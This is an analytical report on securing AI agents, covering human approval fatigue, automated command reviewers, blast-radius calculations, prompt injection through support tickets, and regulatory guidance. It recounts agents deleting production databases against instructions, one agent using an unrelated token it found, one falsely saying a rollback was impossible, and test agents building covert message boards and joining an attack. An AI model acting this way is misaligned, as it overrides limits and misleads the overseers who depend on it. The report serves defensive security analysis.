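The largest experiment on people reviewing agents' requests comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Code used to ask users by default before running most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. The high rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

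Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through an outside company and gave them a coding task with many permission prompts. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

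Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers had no code of their own to lose and didn't know that the study was measuring their approvals, so real developers may be more careful. The drop during long sessions is harder to explain by the testers having little to lose, because that was true throughout each session.

Yan tested 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually, and another left the decisions to an automated reviewer. A third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

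| Group | Unrequested actions blocked (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Approved each action | 60% |
| Automated review | 54% |
| Set standing rules | 40% |

The third group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but stopped fewer unrequested actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions to them, and then approved most of the unrequested actions. A person approved 133 of the 148 that went through. The confidence interval for the gap between the first and third groups runs from 8 to 32 percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

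People did much better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, and the automated reviewer did much worse. The tasks, participants and prompts all differed, so neither study gives a general catch rate for people or software. Together they show that many people approve things they should refuse, even when the request is on the screen.

Some people stop reviewing changes. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had turned on automatic approval. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore learn to approve actions that people accepted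 only because they were tired.

None of these studies tested administrators reviewing changes to an agent's configuration, since all of them concern prompts about an agent's actions. The closest evidence may be Anthropic's finding that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A configuration change resembles a plan more than a single command because it comes less often and contains more to consider. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as disliking the approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

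### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose a larger company makes 1,000 configuration changes a week. Reviewing them all at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which is more than one full-time job. Reviewing only the 40 riskiest takes two hours at that pace, or 10 hours at 15 minutes each.

Whether the shorter list is safer depends on how well the company picks it:

harmful changes caught = harmful changes × share on the list × share the reviewer notices

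Suppose 10 of the 1,000 changes are harmful, eight of those are among the 40 riskiest, and a fresh reviewer notices 80% of the harmful changes they review. A reviewer who checks only the 40 riskiest will catch 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 harmful changes on average. Reviewing all 1,000 catches more only if the reviewer still notices over 64% of the harmful changes across the full 50 hours. If the risk rules put only three harmful changes among the 40, the shorter review catches 2.4 on average, and even a fairly tired reviewer would catch more by checking all 1,000.

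*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which reviewers tire. In this model, sending more actions to a person can make the whole system less safe, so the safest review rate is below 100%. The paper applied the model to real scored data but didn't test human reviewers, so its results don't establish the safest rate for any particular team.

A second reviewer helps if the two work independently. If each misses 20% of harmful changes, both miss

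0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

If the second reviewer copies the first, the pair still misses 20%. If she copies in half of cases and reviews properly in the rest, the pair misses 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12%. The approval portal should therefore hide the first decision until the second person has voted. Choosing reviewers with different expertise also helps, since two payment specialists may overlook the same flaw in the agent's instructions.

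Adding a second reviewer helps little when each reviewer misses most dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of them, and two people reviewing independently at that rate would both miss about 75% (0.864²).

### Whether approval becomes a formality

On this evidence, critics can reasonably argue that approval mostly produces paperwork, because people approve requests without checking them, and that it leads staff to think the organisation is safer than it is. A recorded second signature may even make the organisation less safe if it leads colleagues to stop looking for problems.

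One response is to request approval less often and explain each request more fully. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. In Yan's results, however, the people who saw fewer prompts approved more of the bad actions. Cutting requests probably isn't enough unless the remaining ones give the reviewer a reason to refuse, such as the £150,000 worst case in the refund proposal.

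A company can't tell from a 97% approval rate alone whether the proposals are good or the reviewers are inattentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors in agents' output to see whether people catch them. In the approval portal, the company could plant fake proposals with known errors, which the service would never apply. If a reviewer approves four of 20, the company can estimate that she misses roughly 20% of bad proposals, and it can give her fewer proposals to review or rotate her to other work.

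Another response is to let software do most of the screening. In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only commands run without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which version control can undo. A separate model checks everything else, first with a quick filter that flags anything doubtful, then by reasoning at length about the flagged commands. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which therefore can't influence its decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

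In earlier tests, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the system with synthetic cases, and the changes Anthropic made in response cut the miss rate on those cases from 12% to 7%.

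In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history. An approval gate for configuration changes largely avoids this mistake, because the software checks for an approval whose hash matches the change instead of inferring whether somebody agreed.

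Screening can also catch changes that don't match the request. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but auto mode stopped it.

In Anthropic's experiment, human reviewers caught only six commands that the automated reviewer missed. Using both would have blocked 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the software alone. But those people were reviewing every command, and someone who reviews 40 selected changes a week might add much more. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

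The company should therefore use screening to add changes to the reviewer's list, never to remove those that its fixed rules put there. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that both agents and a human approve high-stakes ones. Those agents should run on different models, or they may all make the same mistake.

A firm should let a configuration change skip human approval only if it can undo everything the agent might do before somebody notices a problem. Being able to restore the old settings is not enough. A new greeting meets this test in an agent that answers questions from public web pages. But suppose the firm raised the refund limit without review, and 100 customers a day received a wrongful £50 refund. If someone noticed after two days, the firm could restore the old limit in a minute but would already have paid out 100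 × 2 × £50 = £10,000. If the agent had disclosed addresses, restoring the settings would not make them private again.

For the most dangerous changes, the firm can leave out the "Approve" button so that it doesn't have to rely on a reviewer's attention. Auto mode is designed never to allow certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and users who want one must leave the mode or run the command themselves. Similarly, the firm's gate could reject any proposal that lets the support agent release supplier payments, no matter who has signed it. Removing that limit would require changing the gate's own rules, with more approvers and a waiting period of several days.

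## How far the safeguards contain a compromised agent

A compromised agent can do more damage than its own role suggests if it can edit other agents or give them work. An organisation can work out the total damage an agent could do, called its blast radius, before anything goes wrong.

### Calculating the blast radius

Start a list with the agent the attacker has taken over. Add every agent that it can edit or command, then every agent that those can edit or command, and repeat until a round adds nothing. The blast radius is the combined permissions of all the agents on the list:

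C₀ = {a}

Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ∪ {agents that a member of Cₖ can edit or command}

blast radius(a) = ⋃ P(b), taken over every b in the final list

Here a is the compromised agent and P(b) is the set of agent b's permissions. Editing agent b gives the attacker everything in P(b). Commanding it may give less, because a firm that narrows permissions at each hand-off only has to count those passed on.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) defines an agent's "effective autonomy" in almost the same way, but includes more links between agents. One agent also counts as influencing another if it can write to a place the other reads. If two agents can exchange messages, each influences the other, since a reply can carry injected text back to the agent that asked. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in agent interactions, describes similar methods that count every resource a principal can reach in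 a permission graph.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 in which agents communicated through shared storage. During internal cybersecurity tests, agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had credentials for the same software repository and used it as a message board. After the experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, newly started agents built another board within two days. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. An assessment of how far a compromised agent can reach should therefore include shared storage, since a list of which agents could edit which others would have shown no connection between these agents.

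The result is a worst case because Parisel assumes that an attacker gains every permission of every agent within reach, although some agents might ignore the injected text. If all of a company's agents read one shared folder, the result may cover the whole company, which doesn't help anyone decide what to fix first. Parisel therefore leaves out links whose potential impact falls below a threshold the organisation chooses.

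This is easy to compute because the number of steps grows at most with the cube of the number of agents, or about a million for 100 agents. Permissions that change during the attack are harder to handle. Parisel cites a result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that it is generally difficult to decide whether a principal can ever acquire a given right. The firm avoids most of this difficulty if a single separate service makes all configuration changes, because the permissions then stay fixed unless somebody approves a change.

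### The firm's three agents

Suppose the support agent has 50 open tickets, each from a different customer, and may read only those customers' records. Hidden text in one ticket exposes only that customer's record, because each session covers one ticket. An attacker who takes over the program that runs all the sessions can read 50 of the 100,000 records, or 0.05%. If the agent had the broad Support role without the restriction to customers with open tickets, the same attacker could read all 100,000.

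Suppose an administrator lets the support agent edit the deployment agent, perhaps so it can pass on fixes for faults that customers report.

| Step | What it adds | Records within reach | Tools within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Support agent | 50 | 6 |
| Round 1 | Deployment agent | 50 | 10, or 11 during a release |
| Round 2, during a release | Everything on the live servers | Up to 105,000 | Up to 30 |

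The deployment agent's Production release role is normally inactive, so on most days the calculation stops after round 1. The attacker gains four tools, including one that installs software on a test server, but no additional records. During a release, the role is active and the agent can install software on the live servers. If those servers also run the customer database and the enforcement point, the attacker's software could bypass both, and the attacker could also reach the finance agent's 5,000 invoices.

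Keeping the role inactive therefore mostly delays the attacker, who could edit the deployment agent's instructions today and wait for the next planned release. The firm would do better to remove the right to edit those instructions, or at least require approval for each edit.

### Repeated attempts at the gate

With a gate, the support agent can only propose changes to the deployment agent, and a person decides. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of bad changes. An attacker who can submit five succeeds at least once with a probability of

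1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

If the first refusal suspends the agent, the attacker gets a second try only after succeeding, and the chance stays at 10%.

The 41% figure depends on the reviewer's decisions being independent and on one approval being enough for the attacker. If the attacker sends the same change five times and the reviewer judges it the same way each time, the extra attempts don't raise the chance of approval. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more than 41% of the time.

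The 10% figure assumes that suspension takes effect at once and covers every agent the attacker controls. If five proposals are already in the queue, the chance returns to 41%, unless the gate cancels the other four when the reviewer refuses one. An attacker who controls three agents gets three first attempts, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. Staff also have to find the cause before they restart the agent. If they restart it four times without finding the cause, the attacker gets five attempts.

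Suspending an agent whenever a reviewer refuses one of its proposals can interrupt legitimate work. If an agent makes 20 legitimate proposals a month and the reviewer refuses 5% of them, the firm will suspend a healthy agent about once a month. An attacker could also use hidden text to make the agent propose something absurd and get it suspended. The firm can probably accept these suspensions for the support agent, which rarely needs to propose changes to other agents.

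None of this helps much if the reviewer is very inattentive. With the same 86% miss rate as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, a reviewer would usually let the first attempt succeed.

### Removing one safeguard at a time

| Safeguard removed | Threat that returns | Example at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | An attacker steers an agent through its input | Hidden text in one ticket can reach all 105,000 records and all 30 tools |
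| MFA | A thief uses an administrator's stolen login | An editor's password is enough to propose a harmful change |
| Approval gate | An employee or agent makes a harmful mistake | An administrator types a refund limit of £500 instead of £50, and it takes effect at once |

The remaining threat, an outsider who finds an open management interface, returns if the firm drops the login itself on any route.

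Removing one safeguard can disable another. Without MFA, a thief who has both the editor's and the approver's passwords can approve their own proposal, so human approval is no longer an independent check. Without roles, an agent may be able to write directly to the stored configuration, bypassing human approval. Without human approval, an intruder with one stolen login or access to an open console can change permissions immediately, including the limits set by roles.

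### Harm within the agent's permissions

Even with all three safeguards working, the attacker who controls the support agent's sessions can still read the 50 records and put one customer's address in a reply to another. The role allows both steps because answering tickets requires them. MFA and the approval gate don't apply, because nobody has impersonated an administrator or changed the agent's configuration. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that such a failure may be formally authorised yet violate the organisation's intent.

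Controls on combinations of actions, such as AgentGuard's, can reduce this kind of harm. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system that likewise refuses prohibited combinations within a session and also compares each action with the task the user declared at the start.

Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on whether a model would fall for an injection. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, the share of attempts that extracted data fell to zero in all four domains, from between 75% and 100%. The check against the declared task cut the success rate of destruction attempts from 38.6% to 4.0% and that of manipulation attempts from 90.5% to 12.1%. The share of tasks the agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

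This method is hard to apply to the support agent, because banning it from sending a message after reading a customer record would stop it from answering tickets. The firm would instead have to check the recipient of each message, but Muruaga's system doesn't examine the details of individual calls. The system also assumes that an attacker can't carry anything from one session to the next, though an agent's shared memory may make that possible.

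A separate mail service could refuse any reply that isn't addressed to the customer who opened the ticket. This would block messages to strangers, but the agent could still send that customer someone else's address or a fraudulent phone number. Giving the agent access to fewer open tickets and fewer fields in each record would reduce how much it could leak, but wouldn't stop it from giving customers misleading or harmful answers.

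### Replit

In three well-known incidents, agents damaged production systems that customers depend on. None involved an attacker, but an attacker directing those agents could have used the same permissions.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps. The agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It was doing development work but had permission to change production data. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but evidently nothing outside the model enforced either instruction.

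The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked, according to his posts reproduced in LatestLY (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised a refund and an investigation, and said the product already had backups and a one-click restore (NDTV, 2025).

The seriousness of the incident is debatable. The Stack considers it largely a social media storm, made worse because Lemkin believed the agent's statement about recovery. The data was recovered, but the agent's access was still a real fault, which Replit fixed by separating the databases. Its documentation now describes a development database for the agent's sessions and a separate production database for the published app, so the agent's changes during development don't directly alter live data.

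### The AWS outage linked to Kiro

The companies in the Replit case broadly agree about what the agent did, but Amazon disputes much of the account of a December 2025 outage at its cloud business, AWS. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, that it chose to delete and recreate an environment, and that a system customers used was down for 13 hours.

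According to the same report, AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer operating it and gave it the same permissions. The engineer also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one region, and prompted no customer inquiries. AWS said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In its statement, Amazon called the outage brief but didn't say how long it lasted or how AWS restored the service. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment.

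Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another of the company's coding tools, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in a second incident. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", although The Decoder also quotes the company as saying that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

Both accounts include permissions that were too broad, so the dispute over whether to blame the AI matters less for containment than it seems. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, the approval that the Financial Times said was missing.

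### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential error while working in a test environment. The company's founder, Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent searched for another credential, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The production database and its backups, both stored on that volume, were gone within nine seconds.

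PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it worked across the whole account. Railway's API carried out the deletion without requiring anyone to confirm it. The agent requested the deletion despite instructions not to take destructive actions unless the user asked.

At first PocketOS could restore only a three-month-old backup, and its customers had no record of bookings for people arriving to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data from its off-site disaster backups. Railway's chief executive told Leib (2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*) that this took 30 minutes once he had connected with Crane. Crane says he publicly alerted the chief executive within 10 minutes of the deletion and still had no answer about recovery more than 30 hours later.

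Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make this choice obvious. A token for the test environment alone would probably have prevented the loss. However, Abdelwahab describes these tokens as limiting where they work, not which operations they allow, so Crane's complaint is still partly right.

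Users could undo deletions made in Railway's dashboard for 48 hours, while deletions made through the programming interface were immediate. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replies that the interface's documentation described such deletions as permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

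Narrower permissions would have prevented or reduced the damage in all three incidents. MFA at login would not have helped, and neither would a gate on configuration changes, since deleting a database doesn't change the agent's instructions, tools or permissions. The firm therefore needs a separate approval rule for destructive actions, and the system that holds the data has to enforce it. Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent to a person's phone.

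### Revocation

When an attacker acts within a compromised agent's permissions, the loss depends partly on how soon somebody cuts the agent off. The support agent receives about 100 new tickets a day. An attacker who controls it for an hour can read the 50 open records and about four more, while one who controls it for 30 days can read about 3,050.

A fast shutdown matters far more when the agent has a broad role. At 10 records a second, the attacker could copy all 100,000 in under three hours. If the firm cuts off access after 10 minutes, the attacker will have copied 6,000. If the firm disables the agent but leaves a copied token valid for another hour, the attacker could copy 36,000 more. Microsoft recommends a fast shutdown that invalidates credentials and tokens, and advises organisations to practise it.

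Stopping one agent may not be enough, because others may already have acted on its output. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart-home service where a planning agent produced a faulty schedule. An assistant read the schedule and sent commands to a lamp. A separate automation agent controlled other devices without reading the schedule. When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, blocking the schedule at its source still let through 13 faulty lamp commands per run, the same number as with no intervention. Stopping the whole team prevented these commands but also shut down the assistant.

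One system, tested by its developers, records which agent has read what and pauses only the agents that faulty data has reached. It blocked all 13 commands and left the automation agent running. The tests assume that an alert correctly identifies the source and that the faulty agent doesn't try to evade the system, so a determined attacker might get past it.

Even automatic containment takes time. In the main tests, 99% of stop commands to the busiest site took 2.3 seconds or less. That was quick enough for the lamp, since the first preventable command came 7.6 seconds after the alert. A stop command would not have saved the PocketOS database, because a single request deleted it. For actions like that, the firm has to rely on limits it set beforehand and on its ability to undo the damage.

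### Logs and backups

Without logs, the firm has to assume that the attacker read every record the agent could open, and warn all 50 customers, or all 100,000 if the agent had the broad role. If logs show that the attacker read only 12 records, the firm can warn just those 12 customers. Microsoft wants each entry to include the agent's identity, the role it used, the resource, the action, the time and any user it was acting for, with a number that links the entries for one job across systems. A log of the model's replies alone is of little use, because a reply may omit what the agent did or describe it wrongly, as Lemkin found when he asked about the rollback.

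Backups can restore deleted data but can't undo a leak. They help only if the agent can't destroy them, so no credential that it can use or find should allow their deletion. PocketOS's ordinary backups failed this test because they were in the same volume as the database, but Railway's disaster backups passed.

The age of the latest backup determines how much work is lost. A firm that backs up nightly can lose up to a day of work, whereas PocketOS at first faced losing three months. A firm also needs to test that it can restore its backups. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

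A delay before deletion, such as Railway's 48 hours, protects data only if someone notices the request before the delay ends. If an agent requests the deletion of a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until Monday morning, the 48 hours will have passed. The system should therefore alert a person when an agent requests a deletion, and the agent's credential must not be able to shorten the delay or switch off the alert.

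## What security agencies require and what organisations do

The Australian Signals Directorate's advice on roles, authentication and approval comes from guidance it wrote with the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. These countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group. CISA (2026) announced the guidance's release on 1 May 2026. The guidance has no legal force of its own, and surveys suggest that many organisations still fall short of it.

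### The guidance of May 2026

The agencies want each agent to have a role-based identity with only the permissions its approved tasks need. They also suggest separating duties between roles such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator. The guidance doesn't define these roles, but the names suggest that one agent plans the work, one reads data and one acts. At the firm, a Reader could open a ticket, an Orchestrator could decide that the customer is owed a refund, and an Actuator could issue it. Any instructions hidden in the ticket would then reach an agent that can't move money. They could still reach the other agents if the Reader passed on a free-text summary, so the firm should let the Reader pass on only fixed fields, such as an order number and a fault code.

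A central service should decide whether to allow each request separately. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates why with a hypothetical support agent that relies on access decisions stored at start-up. An attacker takes over the agent's scheduling component, uses those decisions to reach account-management functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Agents must not change their own privileges. They may pass authority to other agents only with approval, or if that authority has an expiry time and a record of who granted it. A person should approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before an agent takes them.

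The agencies' strictest advice, given in the introduction, is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out the firm's support agent, which reads home addresses, and its finance agent. However, the guidance also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which would hardly be necessary if agents were never used for them. In July 2026, after OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described low-risk work as a starting point and advised organisations to give agents more autonomy and privileges only as confidence grows.

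### Administrators' logins

The agencies ask for "strong authentication" in an appendix but never mention multifactor authentication. Their detailed advice on authentication covers the agents' own keys and certificates, although a stolen administrator password can be just as dangerous as a stolen agent key.

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with the same five agencies and the FBI, is much clearer and tells organisations to "Require MFA and privileged access workstations" for administrative access. A privileged access workstation is a computer that administrators use only for sensitive work, not for email or browsing.

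| | 2024 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems that an organisation runs but didn't develop | Agents based on language models |
| Permissions | RBAC, or preferably ABAC where feasible | Role-based identities, with a decision on each request |
| Administrators | MFA and privileged access workstations | "Strong authentication" |
| Human control | Two people for access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Approval of high-impact actions |

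The guidance in NSA (2024) is intended for a narrower audience of defence contractors and owners of national security systems. It suits AI systems that organisations run on their own premises or in a private cloud, but doesn't apply to organisations that use systems deployed by others, such as a retailer whose agents run on a supplier's platform.

The agencies probably still support MFA, because the 2026 guidance lists the earlier document as further reading and treats AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity. But an organisation that used only the newer guidance as a checklist could protect its agent console with just a password.

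### NIST's unfinished work

NIST is still preparing its advice on agents. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. It received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a conference talk by one of the concept paper's co-authors.

Booth and colleagues propose building an example system from commercial products and publishing a practice guide based on it. They would start with agents inside organisations, such as office assistants, security tools and software development agents, and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. In November, Galluzzo still described the project as planned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from the NIST centre responsible, offers a summary of the comments and invites more. The centre has yet to publish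 a draft project description. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a September 2026 executive order tells US agencies to use instead of AI.)

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post based partly on the comments, gives an early idea of the centre's views. It criticises people for giving agents their own passwords, long-lived keys and broad roles. It also warns that frequent requests for approval lead people to click "allow" without thinking, and mentions approving a plan in advance as one way to reduce these requests.

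NIST is separately working on control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses, including single agents and groups of agents. As of October 2026, the only available draft was an outline for predictive AI from January. US federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, so overlays for agents could eventually affect what they require of their suppliers.

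### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they work. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and stop them. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that answers support requests probably wouldn't be.

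The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The amending law, which Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* links to the cybersecurity requirements, entered into force on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises businesses to update their compliance plans.

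Rules on MFA already bind many organisations, whether or not they use AI:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, an EU directive applied through national laws | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | MFA or continuous authentication "where appropriate" |
| DORA, an EU regulation, and its technical standards | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Strong authentication for privileged access |
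| New York's financial cybersecurity regulation | Firms licensed by the state's financial regulator | MFA for anyone accessing the firm's systems, with some exceptions |
| PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard | Businesses that handle card data, through their contracts | MFA for network access to systems that hold card data |

These rules can cover an agent's console when the console is part of a regulated system. For example, if the firm's agents worked on systems holding card data, PCI DSS would require MFA for administrators connecting to those systems. It exempts automated accounts, which makes sense because an unattended agent can't hold a real second factor.

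Two of these rules also come close to requiring an approval gate. PCI DSS requires documented approval of changes to the production systems it covers. DORA's technical standards require financial firms to ensure that the people who approve changes to their computer systems are independent of those who request and make them. A bank that lets one administrator rewrite a payment agent's instructions may therefore already be breaking the rules if those instructions count as part of the system. It would be unwise to assume they fall outside it just because they are written in ordinary English.

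### What organisations report

Only about a third of companies give each agent its own identity, according to a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*). The survey was run by Postman, which sells tools for building programming interfaces. Three in ten companies let agents use the same credentials as any other program. About four in ten hadn't decided how agents should log in, but some of them may not have needed to yet, since only a quarter of organisations had agents using their interfaces in production.

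Among companies that design their programming interfaces before the software around them, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of those that don't work this way at all. Companies in the first group were also more likely to give every agent its own identity. They run many more agents, which may explain both results.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and found that a similar share of organisations used dedicated identities. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 36% of organisations gave agents dedicated identities, 43% used shared service accounts and 31% let agents work under a person's identity. The percentages overlap because many organisations use several methods. Even if the sample were random, the 36% figure would have a margin of error of about six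 percentage points.

ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports on a survey sponsored by Aembit, which sells identity management for software and so benefits from worrying results. 74% of respondents said agents often get more access than they need, yet 57% had moderate or high confidence that their own agents' access was appropriate.

Data from company systems does not depend on what people remember or believe. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes such data from customers of Nudge Security, another vendor. Among organisations with any agents, the median had seven, and more than half had agents on at least two platforms. Agents often used the credentials of the employee who created them, so the logs recorded their actions under that employee's name. Their access could also stay the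 same after the employee changed jobs. Nudge's customers have bought a product for finding such tools, so they may not be typical.

Human approval is also far from universal. In a survey of over 500 security professionals by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, nearly four in ten organisations required human approval for agents' actions (Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*). No other single safeguard, such as audit trails or isolated environments, was used by more than 40% of them, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*.

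Companies also seem to be relaxing approval requirements. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom now let AI take some actions that a person had to approve a year earlier. This doesn't contradict the SANS result, because an organisation can drop approval for routine actions and keep it for dangerous ones. But roughly three in ten would let an agent investigate a security incident or change a production environment with nobody checking its work. 84% said they could see how AI accesses their systems, but only 49% could audit every action an agent takes.

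Only a quarter of those respondents listed defining exactly what an agent may do among their two main controls for AI, although most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Raghu Nandakumara, who comments on the results, works for Illumio, which sells software for containing attacks.

These figures concern agents' identities and actions. They don't show how many organisations require MFA from the people who manage agents, or a second person's approval for configuration changes.

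### Whether the caution costs too much

Critics can argue that narrow roles and constant approval remove the reason for using agents. Suppose the firm's support agent answers 100 tickets a day and takes 15 steps on each. If a person needs 20 seconds to approve a step, approving them all takes

100 × 15 × 20 seconds = 8.3 hours

An employee who answered the same tickets by hand, at five minutes each, would also need 8.3 hours, so the firm would pay for the agent and save no time.

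Narrow roles create a different problem, because somebody has to work out what the agent needs and fix the role whenever it blocks legitimate work. Nandakumara says companies find this hard and don't want to disrupt the workflow that made the agent useful. Strict rules can also weaken security if employees respond by sharing their own passwords with agents. NIST similarly says consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also the easy one. Spruce Systems (2026), a digital identity company, argued in its comments to NIST for checkpoints that let people review agents' actions without a request at every interaction.

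The agencies want organisations to reserve human approval for high-impact actions instead of requiring it for every step, which keeps the time spent on approvals manageable. If 2% of the support agent's steps are high-impact, a person has 30 to approve each day. At two minutes each, that takes an hour, and the firm still saves about seven. An access role adds almost no delay once somebody has defined it.

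The agencies also argue for caution because rare losses can be large. Saving seven hours of work a day at £25 an hour is worth £175, so a mistake costing £50,000 would cancel 286 days of savings. Until security practices and tests mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". But employees make expensive mistakes too, so the relevant figure is how much the agent adds to the firm's losses, and nobody can estimate that well for a new system.

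There is little direct evidence on how much of a burden the safeguards impose. Muruaga's checks on agents' actions lowered task completion by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points in simulated tasks, a substantial loss that still leaves most of the benefit. The tests didn't include human approval or the work of maintaining roles in a real company.

The objection is much stronger against limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Much of the work companies want to hand over involves customer records, money or production systems, and permanently banning agents from it would give up most of their value. The Australian Signals Directorate itself expects agents to improve productivity and become a "powerful force multiplier" for people defending computer systems.

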